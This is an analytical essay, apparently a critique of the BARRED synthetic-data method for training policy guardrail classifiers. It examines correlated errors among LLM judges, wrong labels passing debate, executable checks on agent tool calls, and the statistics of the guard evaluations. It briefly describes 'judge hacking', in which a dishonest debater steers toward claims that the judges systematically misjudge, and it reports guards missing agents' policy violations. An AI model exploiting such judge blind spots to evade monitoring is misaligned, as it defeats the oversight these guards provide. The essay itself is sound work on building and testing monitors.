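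Even so, these debates raised the models' individual accuracy from 35% to 77% on puzzles with four characters and from 23% to 45% on puzzles with eight. In such puzzles, a model can test each argument against the clues, so a good argument has an advantage over a popular one. The same should be true of the rule about plans, but less so of health advice, where a judge has more reason to be influenced by how many others disagree.

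### Why similar judges make the same mistakes

The method can keep a wrong label out of the data only if at least one judge rejects it. How often both judges accept the same wrong label depends on their error correlation, ρ, which measures how much they tend to make mistakes on the same examples. It is 0 when their errors are independent and 1 when they always err together.

For two judges with the same error rate e, the chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong is

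e + ρ(1 − e)

If each judge is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the second judge misses 10% of the first judge's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.7, the second judge misses 73%, and at 0.95 it misses almost 96%, even though it costs as much as the first.

Yang and colleagues estimated this correlation by asking the same model several times which of two answers was better, with enough randomness in its output for the verdicts to vary. The questions came from LLMBar, a set of 419 comparisons designed to be difficult for judges. The correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for juries made of one Qwen3 model and between 0.66 and 0.71 for juries made of one MiniMax model.

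Their statistical model explains what such numbers mean. Each question has its own probability q that a fresh verdict will be right. These probabilities follow a beta distribution, which describes how values between 0 and 1 are spread:

q ~ Beta(ps, (1 − p)s), where s = 1/ρ − 1

Here p is the judge's average accuracy. When ρ is close to 1, s is close to 0, and almost every q is close to either 0 or 1. That means the judge gets a given question right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time, so asking again adds little. For juries on LLMBar, this model's predictions of accuracy had a median error of 0.8 points, while predictions that assumed independent errors were off by 7.8 points. A majority vote over five verdicts from the smallest Qwen3 model was right 48.2% of the time, compared with 46.3% for a single verdict.

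BARRED's judges may be less correlated than these juries, which used identical instructions. LLMBar's difficulty may also have raised the juries' correlation, since a question designed to mislead tends to mislead a model every time. But BARRED also asks for difficult examples, so the same effect may apply to its judges.

Yang and colleagues found that even a jury of different models did worse than it would have if the models' errors were independent. They also had pairs of judges discuss their verdicts, and the largest gains came from pairing a weak model with a strong one. For example, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and GLM-5.1 together improved by 24 points to 89.7%. But the program counted any first answer it could not read as a vote for the first option, and it kept no record of how often this happened. Some of the gain could therefore come from the program being able to read a later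 answer, rather than from the discussion.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that even judges of quite different designs share errors. They studied Jev, a model that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no reasoning. They took its 84 most confident errors on criteria with graded levels and gave the same cases to fast, inexpensive models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. These models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts, whereas independent errors would produce a match in 50.3%. For a second model of Jev's type, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Majority votes among the judges were not significantly more accurate than the best single judge.

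Some of these errors may not be the judges' fault. Human raters had disagreed with each other on 62 of the 72 cases that more than one person rated. The judges' instructions also differed from the raters', and Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions missing from the judges' criteria. A company's one-sentence rule can also leave things out, and judges from different companies may all fill the gap in the same way.

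These results also limit how much BARRED could gain from adding a confidence filter. In the human experiments of Carro and colleagues, post-debate verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all verdicts. A similar threshold in BARRED might remove many doubtful examples, but it would remove few of the wrong labels that both judges accept with confidence.

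### Whether opposed instructions make the errors differ

BARRED's judges differ only in their instructions, and Mazza and Levi don't report how often the judges' errors coincide. The opposed personas should help with one kind of error, mislabeling replies that are close to the line between information and advice. A lenient judge and a strict judge will tend to err in opposite directions on these replies, so they are unlikely to accept the same wrong label.

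Other errors have nothing to do with leniency. Suppose a chatbot sends a customer a map link whose web address contains a technician's latitude and longitude. A judge that overlooks the coordinates will find no disclosure, however strict it is. If GPT-5-mini tends to overlook them, both judges will accept the label "compliant". Laddha and colleagues found that personas had little effect on their strongest judges, which also suggests that judges with different personas can make the same errors.

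Opposed instructions are useful only if they make the judges err on different examples without making either judge much less accurate. A low correlation between the judges isn't enough, because a persona can reduce it by adding new errors. Two judges who toss coins have a correlation of 0, but their agreement is no evidence that a label is correct.

This would be easy to check. The human-made tests for the four rules contain 634 examples, and each judge could label them without seeing the other's answer. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂, and both are wrong on a share b of the examples, the correlation is

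ρ = (b − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

If each judge were wrong on 10% of cases and both were wrong on 6%, for instance, the correlation between their errors would be 0.56. At its published accuracy, GPT-5-mini makes about 90 errors on these tests, which is enough for a rough estimate, though more than half of them are about health advice. Repeating the calculation for two copies with neutral instructions would show whether the personas make a difference, and repeating it with another company's model in place of one copy would show whether BARRED should make that replacement.

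### Errors that a debater can find

Carro and colleagues describe an argument from *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) that a dishonest debater can win by steering towards claims that the judge systematically gets wrong. Voudouris and colleagues propose diverse juries as a possible remedy, but predict that a jury whose members share a bias will preserve the error, however many members it has.

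The panel experiments are consistent with this prediction, since going from three judges to seven didn't significantly change the final accuracy. But they are a limited test, because Voudouris and colleagues argue that a jury must withstand the worst claims a debater could find, and the debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiments had to defend whichever statements they were given.

BARRED's advocate can't choose what to defend either, but the generator has much more freedom. It can write any example that fits the instantiation and use the judges' objections to revise a rejected one. It has no goal of deceiving the judges, but it stops as soon as both accept an example, even if they accept it because they misread it.

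## How a wrong label can pass the debate

Since BARRED never reconsiders an accepted example, the number of wrong labels in its data depends on how many drafts start out wrong, how often each judge accepts a wrong draft, and how often the judges make the same mistake.

### The share of wrong labels

Let q be the share of drafts that deserve their label. A judge accepts a right label with probability a and a wrong one with probability b, and ρ is the correlation between the judges' errors. The chance that both judges accept a right label is

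A = a² + ρa(1 − a)

and the chance that both accept a wrong one is

B = b² + ρb(1 − b)

The squared term is the chance for judges who decide independently, and the rest comes from their tendency to give the same verdict. Among the examples that both judges accept, the share with a wrong label is

(1 − q)B / [(1 − q)B + qA]

Suppose 70% of draft labels are correct, and each judge accepts 90% of the correct labels and 20% of the wrong ones. These numbers are illustrative, because Mazza and Levi don't report any of them.

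| Check on the drafts | Wrong labels among accepted examples |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Two judges who always err together (ρ = 1) | 8.7% |
| Two judges with ρ = 0.7 | 6.9% |
| Two judges with independent errors (ρ = 0) | 2.1% |

A second judge adds nothing if it always makes the same mistakes as the first. Yang and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.7 between judges' errors in juries made of one MiniMax model. At that level, adding a second judge only reduces the share of wrong labels among accepted examples from 8.7% to 6.9%. Better drafts would help more. If 85% of them were right instead of 70%, the share of wrong labels would fall from 6.9% to 3.0%.

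The formula covers only the first vote. The second round adds examples on which the judges split, and wrong labels are more common among these. The formula also gives every wrong draft the same chance of acceptance. Real judges will reject nearly every blatant leak but may accept nearly every well-hidden one, so the remaining errors will tend to be similar.

### What retries add

BARRED rewrites a rejected draft and has the judges vote again, so a wrong label gets several chances to pass. Some draws pair an instantiation with a label it rules out. If the generator keeps to the instantiation, the label is wrong for every draft. The judges accept at least one of four independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − B)⁴, which is 15% at ρ = 0 and 48% at ρ = 0.7.

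Hopeless combinations also get more attempts than the others, because a good draft usually leaves the loop after its first vote. Suppose 100 of 1,000 combinations are hopeless and the other 900 yield a right draft 78% of the time, which keeps the overall share of right first drafts at 70%. At ρ = 0.7, a single attempt at each combination gives 6.9% wrong labels, as before. With up to four attempts, the judges accept about 942 examples, of which 91 (9.6%) have wrong labels.

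Real attempts are not independent. A judge who notices a fault will probably notice it again in the next version, which makes a later acceptance less likely. But the generator can also use the objections to remove the detail the judges noticed without making the label right. BARRED could store the number of attempts with each accepted example, so that a reviewer could start with the examples that took the most attempts.

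### Where wrong labels come from

In the simplest case, both judges misread the text in the same way, for example by overlooking a technician's coordinates inside a map link. The rule is clear and the evidence is in the text, so a more careful reader would catch the mistake.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, give a rough idea of how many questionable labels remain after a model checks its own work. They had a Qwen model write short messages to fit a chosen answer, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. The same model then answered without seeing the intended answer, and they kept only the messages for which the two matched. A model from another family relabelled 1,065 of these messages and disagreed with 37 of the labels, or 3.5%. The true error rate may differ, because the second model may have been wrong about some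 of the 37, and both models may have made the same mistake on other messages.

A different problem arises when the policy's wording doesn't settle the case. For instance, the repetition rule doesn't say whether the first message counts towards the "3 times", so a conversation with exactly three identical messages has no right label until the company chooses one.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes detecting such rules by having a panel of reasonable interpreters judge the same case and using the entropy of their verdicts to measure ambiguity. With two possible verdicts, entropy is 0 bits if everyone agrees, 0.47 if one in ten dissents, and 1 if the panel splits evenly. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) cites research in which interpreters of the same principles for AI systems agreed only 73% of the time.

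The measure works only if the interpreters differ. If two copies of GPT-5-mini both count the first message by default, their verdicts will match and the measure will miss the ambiguity.

Sometimes the policy is clear but the text lacks a fact needed to apply it. For example, a chatbot might tell a customer that "unit 12" is at certain coordinates. This could be a violation if unit 12 is a technician's van, but not if it is a depot. BARRED's judges must answer true or false, so they have to guess, and two copies of one model will often guess the same way.

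*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du et al., 2026) reports this problem in PolicyGuardBench, a benchmark that pairs records of web browsing with policies. The paper selected 4,640 of the benchmark's 12,000 cases in which the visible information was enough to decide whether the policy was violated and agreed with the benchmark's label. Without additional training, Qwen3-14B missed 9.9% of the violations in the full benchmark but only 0.4% in this subset. The selection exaggerates the difference because it also removed 207 cases whose labels contradicted the visible evidence, but many of the other excluded cases lacked information that a judge would need. The benchmark also contained 49 cases in groups with identical inputs but conflicting labels, so no classifier could match all of their labels.

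Finally, a clear policy may still differ from what its owner meant. The GPS rule forbids disclosing coordinates, so both judges should call a chatbot's reply compliant if it says a technician is parked outside 14 Mill Street. A company that wrote the rule to protect its staff would presumably disagree. A better judge, or an annotator who had only the rule, would also call the reply compliant, so the owner has to read some examples to discover the problem.

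### An accepted plan that names its tools

One of the training examples that Mazza and Levi print for the task about plans may have a wrong label. An AI agent has to find out how many times people edited Wikipedia's article on photosynthesis before the end of 2022, and it must first write a plan. A valid plan uses only the listed tools, ends with the closing tag, and "refers to tools abstractly" instead of writing explicit tool calls.

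Both judges rejected the draft with the unlisted Wikipedia interface. BARRED then accepted a rewritten plan that uses only listed tools but refers to seven of the eight by their exact names. For example, the agent is supposed to use "visit_page", "page_down" and "page_up" to go through the revision history. In an abstract version, the agent would open the history and scroll through it.

The label is defensible because a tool call normally includes inputs, such as the address of the page to visit, and the plan contains none. Also, the instructions only forbid the agent to "detail individual tool calls", and naming a tool arguably doesn't do that. But if "abstractly" means anything more than leaving out the inputs, the plan breaks the rule.

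The judge's objection to the first draft may have caused the problem. The judge listed all eight permitted tools by name, and the generator, which had named none of them, put seven into its next version. If the judges often object to unlisted tools in this way, other rewritten plans will contain the names too, and the student will learn that naming tools is acceptable. A text search for the eight names would show how many accepted plans contain them, and the company could then decide whether that is a problem.

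### Why patterned errors do more damage

Patterned errors do more harm than random ones because a student model learns whatever helps it predict its training labels. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) calls patterned errors "systematic errors".

Suppose 100 training dialogues give the coordinates of a service centre, and 20 of them are wrongly labelled "violation". If the 20 have nothing in common, the student's best prediction for all 100 is still "compliant", because that label is right for the other 80. But if the 20 are the only ones that contain a map link, the student can predict every label by learning to treat map links as violations.

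Khan and Misri compared random and patterned errors by changing labels in a training set of 2,818 messages. The student, a model of about 395 million parameters, chose among fixed answers, such as twelve support topics. A random error replaced the right answer with any of the others, while a patterned error always replaced it with the answer that trained students most often confused with it, such as labeling a login question as a password question.

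| Wrong labels added | Accuracy on unchanged test labels (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 | – |
| 10%, random | 86.7 | −0.2 |
| 20%, random | 83.5 | −3.4 |
| 40%, random | 78.1 | −8.7 |
| 20%, patterned | 79.4 | −7.4 |

Patterned errors in 20% of the labels did more than twice as much damage as random errors in 20%, and nearly as much as random errors in 40%. Khan and Misri estimate that the full set with 20% random errors was worth about 1,100 clean examples, and the set with patterned errors about 455. These figures are rough because they ran each condition only once. They also used the test examples to find out which answers students confuse, and this may have made the patterned errors look more harmful than they are.

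The experiment doesn't apply directly to a guardrail with two labels. Each example then has only one possible wrong label, so the only possible pattern is in which examples are mislabelled. Khan and Misri chose the mislabelled examples at random even in the patterned condition, so about 80% of the labels for each answer were correct. When both judges misread every map link, all the labels for examples with map links are wrong, and the student has no correct majority to learn from.

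Errors from real models are a closer match. Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026), in *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, trained small models to find things like people, places and diseases in text. On four datasets, small models trained on a large model's labels scored within about three F1 points of the large model. Small models trained on the datasets' reference labels scored 9 to 17 points higher. If the large model's errors had been scattered, the small models should have averaged out more of them. Some of the gap may come from annotation conventions that the large model didn't know, but a company's unwritten understanding of its rule would cause the same problem.

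Merdjanovska and colleagues also tried to limit the damage from wrong labels during training, by ignoring labels that differed from the student's prediction when the student had low confidence in that prediction. The best version for each dataset raised F1 by 0.8 to 2.0 points on average with one small student model. Such a method can ignore a wrong label only if the student predicts a different one, so it will miss errors whose pattern the student has learned.

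Newer models still make errors that follow a pattern. In *Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini replaced the much older GPT-3.5 as an annotator. Its labels had almost no errors on two datasets, but on two others its errors were still concentrated in particular clusters of examples within a category.

### Having people check the labels

Mazza and Levi report no human check of the training labels. They also don't report how many wrong labels a person found when verifying the synthetic test sets, though that number would be a good estimate of the error rate in the training data.

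A company could check a random sample of the accepted examples. If it read 100 and found seven wrong labels, the true error rate would probably be between 3% and 14%. If it found none, the rate could still be as high as 3%. A sample this small can also miss a recurring error. If the same misreading affects ten examples in a thousand, a sample of 100 has a 35% chance of containing none of them.

A better plan is to read at least one example for each combination of instantiation and label. The most damaging errors probably cluster by instantiation, which BARRED already chooses for every example. When the reader finds a wrong label, the company can inspect the other examples from the same instantiation. If the texts are short, reading every example is also feasible, since a thousand examples at a minute each take about 17 hours. The reader should be someone who can decide what the policy means,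 because an outside annotator can catch misreadings of the policy but not a policy that fails to express what its owner wanted.

Another model can help decide which messages to read first. In Khan and Misri's experiment, the student was wrong on about 40% of the 37 messages that the two labelling models labelled differently, compared with 12% of the rest. Those 37 messages would take less than an hour to read, but they accounted for only 11% of the student's mistakes.

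### Using disagreement between judges

Disagreement can also show that the policy needs rewriting. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) used disagreement this way when they prepared training data for a content moderation model. They wrote a policy and had Claude 3 Opus reword it as much as possible without changing its meaning. A labelling system based on GPT-4 applied both versions to the same texts, and people reviewed only the texts whose labels differed. The team kept the label more faithful to the original policy, clarified the wording, and repeated the process until the F1 between the two sets of labels exceeded 0.9.

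This test could expose the problem with "3 times". A model rewording the rule might write "sends the same message three times", which counts the first message, while the labelling system, applying the original rule, might not count it. The different labels would lead a person to the phrase that needs fixing. But if the reworded rule also said "repeats it three times", the labels might match and the ambiguity would remain.

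If two versions of a policy each flag 100 texts and their F1 is 0.9, they have 90 in common and disagree about 20. Chakrabarti and colleagues had people settle the remaining disagreements after the last round. People never looked at the texts on which the two versions agreed, so they would have missed a violation that the labelling system overlooked both times. They would also have missed the reply about Mill Street, because a faithful rewording of the GPS rule still mentions only coordinates.

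*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes using disagreement between classifiers as a label. The team split its training data into two halves and trained a strict and a loose classifier on each, using different proportions of safe to unsafe examples to make them differ. The report is inconsistent about which proportion makes a classifier strict. Each pair then labelled the half it hadn't trained on, and the team marked an example "controversial" if the two disagreed. The finished guardrail treats controversial content as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

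Which mode scores higher depends on the benchmark. On prompts from the Aegis benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, it had 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. The benchmarks evidently have different thresholds for what counts as unsafe, so a single set of safe and unsafe labels would have fitted one of them badly.

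BARRED could do the same with little extra work, because it already has a lenient and a strict judge. It could label the drafts they disagree on as "disputed" and store them instead of rewriting or discarding them. The student would then learn where the disputed range is, and the company could choose how to treat it without generating new data. This wouldn't catch errors that both judges agree on, and it would be a poor fix for a vague rule that the owner could clarify in one sentence. It makes most sense for a rule like the one about health advice, where the line is a matter of degree.

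### Labels from executable checks

For some policies, a program can decide the label. For example, it could check that a plan ends with the closing tag or find every pair of coordinates in a dialogue, but it couldn't determine whether an explanation of eye infections amounts to advice.

Shang and colleagues at Amazon Web Services built AgentPolicyForge around such checks. It produces training data for a guard that examines an AI agent's tool calls before they run. The policies come from templates in ten families, including limits on amounts, restricted hours and access to other people's records. One template produces the policy "Each transfer must not exceed $500" and code that compares the proposed amount with the limit.

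To create an example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes a request meant to lead to a compliant or violating call. Claude Sonnet 5 acts as the agent and proposes a call without seeing the policy. The framework runs the call in a resettable simulated system and labels what the agent actually proposed. The label therefore isn't automatically wrong when the agent does something unexpected, whereas in BARRED a generator that misses its target label can produce a wrong label.

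Sonnet 5 and the executable check can each label a call. Sonnet 5 does this by reading the policy and the record of what happened. The table compares their labels on all 3,311 records that Shang and colleagues released for training and development.

| Verdict of the executable check | Sonnet 5: compliant | Sonnet 5: violation |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 1,930 | 11 |
| Violation | 180 | 915 |
| Cannot decide | 146 | 129 |

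The check couldn't decide 275 cases. In the other 3,036, it disagreed with Sonnet 5 191 times (6.3%), nearly always because Sonnet 5 accepted a case that the check called a violation. Sonnet 5 called 16% of the check's violations compliant, but only 0.6% of the check's compliant cases violations. If the check was right, the model's labels contain a systematic error. However, Shang and colleagues haven't settled all the conflicts, and an executable check can be wrong too. For policies that require dual approval, for instance, the code only verifies that an approval field has a value, not that two people approved.

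#### Training on each kind of label

Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B for ten rounds on Sonnet 5's labels, then repeated the training with the check's labels. Both runs used only calls that the check could decide. The guard had to judge each call from the policy, the request and the information available before the call ran.

The tests used 1,070 episodes from scenario types that appeared in the training material and 304 from types that didn't. Half the episodes in each test contained a violation. In the table, "missed" is the percentage of violating episodes in which a forbidden call ran, and "blocked" is the percentage of compliant episodes in which the guard stopped a call or the agent refused.

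| System | Familiar scenarios: missed | Familiar scenarios: blocked | New scenarios: missed | New scenarios: blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 agent without the policy | 98.5 | 0.0 | 99.3 | 0.0 |
| Sonnet 5 agent with the policy | 14.8 | 8.8 | 13.2 | 9.2 |
| PolicyGuard-4B | 32.5 | 2.8 | 28.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-6-luna, prompted | 16.6 | 15.1 | 13.8 | 19.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 10.5 | 5.2 | 14.5 | 6.6 |
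| Clef-Flash (9B), prompted | 13.5 | 12.1 | 10.5 | 13.2 |
| Phi-4 (14B), prompted | 15.0 | 28.4 | 17.1 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 19.6 | 3.6 | 17.1 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on Sonnet 5's labels | 8.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on the check's labels | 11.4 | 6.5 | 11.2 | 2.6 |

Training on either kind of label reduced the number of violations the guard missed. The guard trained on Sonnet 5's labels missed the fewest of any system, though it blocked more compliant episodes than the guard trained on the code check's labels. At first sight, a model's labels seem at least as useful as those from code. This is surprising because training on labels that excuse violations should have made the guard miss more of them.

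The comparison doesn't isolate label quality because the two guards trained on different calls as well as different labels. Each run generated and selected its own examples, and in every round the guard's latest mistakes influenced which examples it trained on next. Shang and colleagues also trained each guard only once.

Another of their experiments shows how much such differences can matter. The framework keeps a list of strategies for provoking violations, which grew from 18 to 25 during training on Sonnet 5's labels. When the team repeated that training with the original 18 strategies, the guard missed 10.8% of violations in familiar scenarios and blocked 6.7% of compliant episodes. These rates nearly match those from training on the check's labels, even though this run still used Sonnet 5's labels.

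The two guards may also differ mainly in how cautious they are. In the new scenarios, the one trained on Sonnet 5's labels missed 12 violations and blocked nine compliant episodes, while the other missed 17 and blocked four, so both made 21 errors. A change in caution can easily produce this kind of difference. The guard can flag a call for verification without blocking it. When the researchers counted every such flag as a block, the Sonnet-trained guard's misses in familiar scenarios fell from 8.2% to 3.0%, while its wrongly blocked episodes rose from 7.5% to 12.5%.

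The test labels might favour Sonnet 5 as well. Sonnet 5 proposed them, and the team kept only those that a human reviewer approved and for which the check gave a definite verdict. In a later blind review of 100 episodes, a person agreed with 98 of the labels, so probably few are wrong. But the selection could have removed some of the cases where Sonnet 5's judgement was weakest.

A cleaner experiment would train two guards on the same calls, with labels that differ only in the 191 conflicts, and repeat the training several times. People would first have to decide which label was right in each conflict. The same experiment would suit BARRED's task about plans, because a short program could check the closing tag and search for tool names in all 1,000 training examples. The judges would then decide only what the program can't check.

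## How well the trained classifiers perform

Mazza and Levi generated 1,000 accepted examples for each of their four rules and trained two kinds of student model on them. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, through Microsoft's Azure service with default settings. They also trained models from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family, ranging from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

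The Qwen students used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. For each weight matrix it adapts, LoRA trains two thin matrices and adds their product to the original. If the original matrix is 5,000 by 5,000, ordinary training adjusts 25 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 trains 80,000. The 14-billion-parameter model used rank 8, and the smaller models used rank 16.

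The students learned to predict only the labels, not the generator's reasons. Trained and untrained models received the same classification prompt, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But the prompt was not adapted to the untrained models, although Levi's own 2024 system improves prompts with synthetic boundary cases. Comparing the students with GPT-5-mini using a prompt improved this way would have been a harder test.

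### The four test sets

| Rule | Source of the human-made cases | Human-made | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated messages | 34 from DynaBench, 124 added | 158 | 114 |
| GPS coordinates | 22 from DynaBench, 90 added | 112 | 117 |
| Plans | 82 plans for research tasks and 82 altered versions | 164 | 124 |
| Health advice | 200 texts from an existing benchmark | 200 | 123 |

"Human-made" is a loose description. For the two DynaBench rules, about four fifths of the cases are additions that Mazza and Levi call "human-annotated", which means people labelled them but may not have written them. The DynaBench labels also needed converting, because they apply to whole policies. When a dialogue violated a policy, the converted labels marked it as violating only the rules the annotator had named. A dialogue that broke the GPS rule would count as compliant if the annotator had named only some other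 broken rule.

The plans needed the most work. They come from GAIA, a benchmark of complex tasks for AI assistants. The original set had 112 plans intended as invalid examples, but all had the same fault, a missing closing tag, which a classifier could have detected from the last line alone. Mazza and Levi restored the tags, used 30 plans as seeds for generation and kept the other 82 as valid cases. A person then introduced different faults into those plans to make the invalid cases. The new test is much better than the original, but it uses faults a person invented rather than ones an AI agent made in practice.

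The health advice test is the most independent of Mazza and Levi, because its texts and labels come from a benchmark of 5,656 examples that other researchers published in 2023. The seeds came from the same benchmark, so the students had the advantage of training on texts similar in style to the test's. A company with its own logs would have the same advantage.

### Accuracy on the human-made tests

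The table gives accuracy in percent. The test sets are roughly balanced, so guessing would score about 50.

| Model | Repeated messages | GPS coordinates | Plans | Health advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, trained | 96 | 87 | 93 | 89 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained | 93 | 85 | 92 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 92 | 80 | 87 | 79 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, untrained | 52 | 70 | 52 | 80 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained | 48 | 53 | 50 | 60 |
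| GPT-5-mini | 94 | 87 | 92 | 73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90 | 82 | 80 | 85 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 89 | 77 | 87 | 75 |

Before training, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did about as well as guessing on three of the four rules. Training on BARRED's examples, which no person had labelled, raised its accuracy by 25 to 45 points.

Mazza and Levi's claim in their lay summary that the small models "consistently outperformed much larger AI systems" is less well supported. The trained GPT-4.1-nano does have the best or joint best score on every test, including the synthetic ones, but the 14-billion-parameter Qwen student scores one point below GPT-5-mini on repeated messages and two points below it on GPS coordinates. The two tie on plans, and the Qwen student beats GPT-5-mini only on health advice, where it ties with GPT-4.1.

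GPT-5-mini beats the 3-billion-parameter student on three of the four human-made tests, by two, seven and five points, so these results don't fully support the stronger claim in the paper's conclusion that students of this size match or beat frontier models. The student beats gpt-oss-safeguard-20B on three rules and ties with it on plans, which is impressive for a model with less than a sixth of the parameters.

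Almost all of the trained GPT-4.1-nano's lead over GPT-5-mini comes from the health advice rule. On the other three rules combined, the trained model classified about 402 of 434 cases correctly and GPT-5-mini about 397. A company could still prefer the trained model for its speed and price, but the model is unlikely to be noticeably more accurate on those three rules.

GPT-4.1-nano is the best student, but a company can't run it on its own hardware because OpenAI has not released the weights. Among the open models, going from 3 to 14 billion parameters adds one point on the rule about repeated messages and five or six on the other rules. Mazza and Levi conclude that simpler tasks need less capacity. A company could therefore start with a small model and move to a larger one only if its tests show a benefit.

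### Which differences are larger than chance

On repeated messages, the trained GPT-4.1-nano scored 96% and GPT-5-mini 94%. The standard error of the difference between two accuracies p₁ and p₂, each measured on n cases, is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

With n = 158, the standard error is 2.4 points, so the student's real advantage could be from −3 to +7 points, using an approximate 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors in each direction). On health advice, where the scores are 89% and 73% on 200 cases, the standard error is 3.8 points and the interval runs from about 8 to 24 points, so only the health advice difference is clearly larger than chance.

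This formula relies on the central limit theorem, which describes large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against using the theorem on small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained a model's true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. For a single model's accuracy, they recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which is more reliable on small samples. For the trained GPT-4.1-nano, the Wilson intervals are 92–98% on repeated messages, 80–92% on GPS coordinates, 88–96% on plans and 84–93% on health advice.

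Because both models classified the same cases, a more precise comparison would count only those that one model got right and the other got wrong. Mazza and Levi don't report how many there were, but the published scores imply that, on repeated messages, the student got at most four more cases right than GPT-5-mini. The result would favour the student most if the models differed on only four cases and the student was right on all of them. Even then, two equally good models would produce a split that one-sided 12.5% of the time, so the difference can't be significant at the usual 5% level.

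On health advice, the student made about 22 errors and GPT-5-mini made about 54. Chance would produce such an uneven split less than once in a thousand tests, even if the two never misclassified the same text, which is the least favourable case for the student.

None of this accounts for differences between training runs. The main results have one score per student, and a second run on the same data might score slightly higher or lower. The 164 cases in the plan test are also not independent, because they derive from only 82 plans, and a model that misreads a plan may misjudge the altered version too. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals that ignore such grouping can be badly wrong, and that the standard correction is unreliable on small tests.

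### How a student can beat its teacher

GPT-5-mini wrote and judged every training example, yet two of the classifiers trained on these examples are far more accurate than GPT-5-mini on health advice. There are several plausible reasons for this, but Mazza and Levi didn't test any of them.

GPT-5-mini may apply a different definition of "advice" from the people who labelled the benchmark. The untrained GPT-4.1-nano scored 80% on this test, seven points above GPT-5-mini, although it did much worse on the other three rules. It probably isn't better at interpreting health texts, but the definition it applies may be closer to the annotators'. In that case, much of the student's lead over its teacher existed before training, which added only nine points.

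This can't explain the 14-billion-parameter Qwen student, which rose from 60% to 85%. It must have learned a definition from the training data that is closer to the benchmark's than the one GPT-5-mini applies when prompted. The equal split of target labels may have helped. If GPT-5-mini tends to count medical information as advice, it would flag too many texts when used as a classifier. But when generating the training data, it had to write "no health advice" examples about half the time, and some of the accepted ones contain medical information, such as the explanation of vaccine adjuvants. A student trained on them could learn a narrower definition.

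Another explanation is that the labels in the training data, which two judges had to accept, are better than GPT-5-mini's individual verdicts.

The student could also average out some of the remaining errors, as Khan and Misri's student did when a few labels were wrong at random. A theorem in *Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025) shows that, in a simplified setting with unlimited data, a student can tolerate more label noise than its teacher if it learns from the teacher's two most likely labels for each example instead of only the top one. This doesn't carry over to BARRED, which has only two labels, because a list of two candidates would always contain both and teach the student nothing.

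Mazza and Levi have published their test sets, so somebody could check the first explanation in an afternoon by sorting GPT-5-mini's 54 or so errors by type. If nearly all of them come from labeling information as advice, adding a sentence to the prompt that defines advice as guidance someone can act on might remove much of the gap, and would be cheaper for the company than training a model. If the errors go in both directions, a difference in definition is less likely and the case for training is stronger.

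### Why synthetic tests give higher scores

Mazza and Levi also tested every model on human-verified synthetic examples, which they generated much like the training data but from new seeds, dimensions and instantiations. The trained GPT-4.1-nano scored 93% on repeated messages, 98% on GPS coordinates, 98% on plans and 99% on health advice. The next table shows how many points higher or lower each model scored on these examples than on the human-made test.

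| Model | Repeated messages | GPS coordinates | Plans | Health advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, trained | −3 | +11 | +5 | +10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained | −2 | +12 | +6 | +13 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, untrained | +8 | +15 | +1 | +11 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained | +6 | +6 | −10 | +12 |
| GPT-5-mini | −4 | +11 | +1 | +21 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | +15 | −22 | +12 |

The synthetic tests for GPS coordinates and health advice are apparently easier for all the models, because those that never trained on BARRED's data improved by similar amounts to the students. The students' high synthetic scores on these rules may therefore not come from having seen a thousand examples in the same style. Easier tests would be expected if the generation procedure dropped the cases that its judges couldn't agree on. The person who verified the examples could correct wrong labels but could not restore difficult cases that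 had been dropped.

On plans, by contrast, GPT-4.1 scored 22 points lower on the synthetic version, while both students scored higher. The generated plans contain traps such as a closing tag in the middle of the text, and the students had trained on similar ones. GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-safeguard-20B also did well, perhaps because they reason before answering and can check each requirement. The students' 98% is a good result if AI agents produce plans with such traps, but otherwise it is little evidence of how the students would perform in use.

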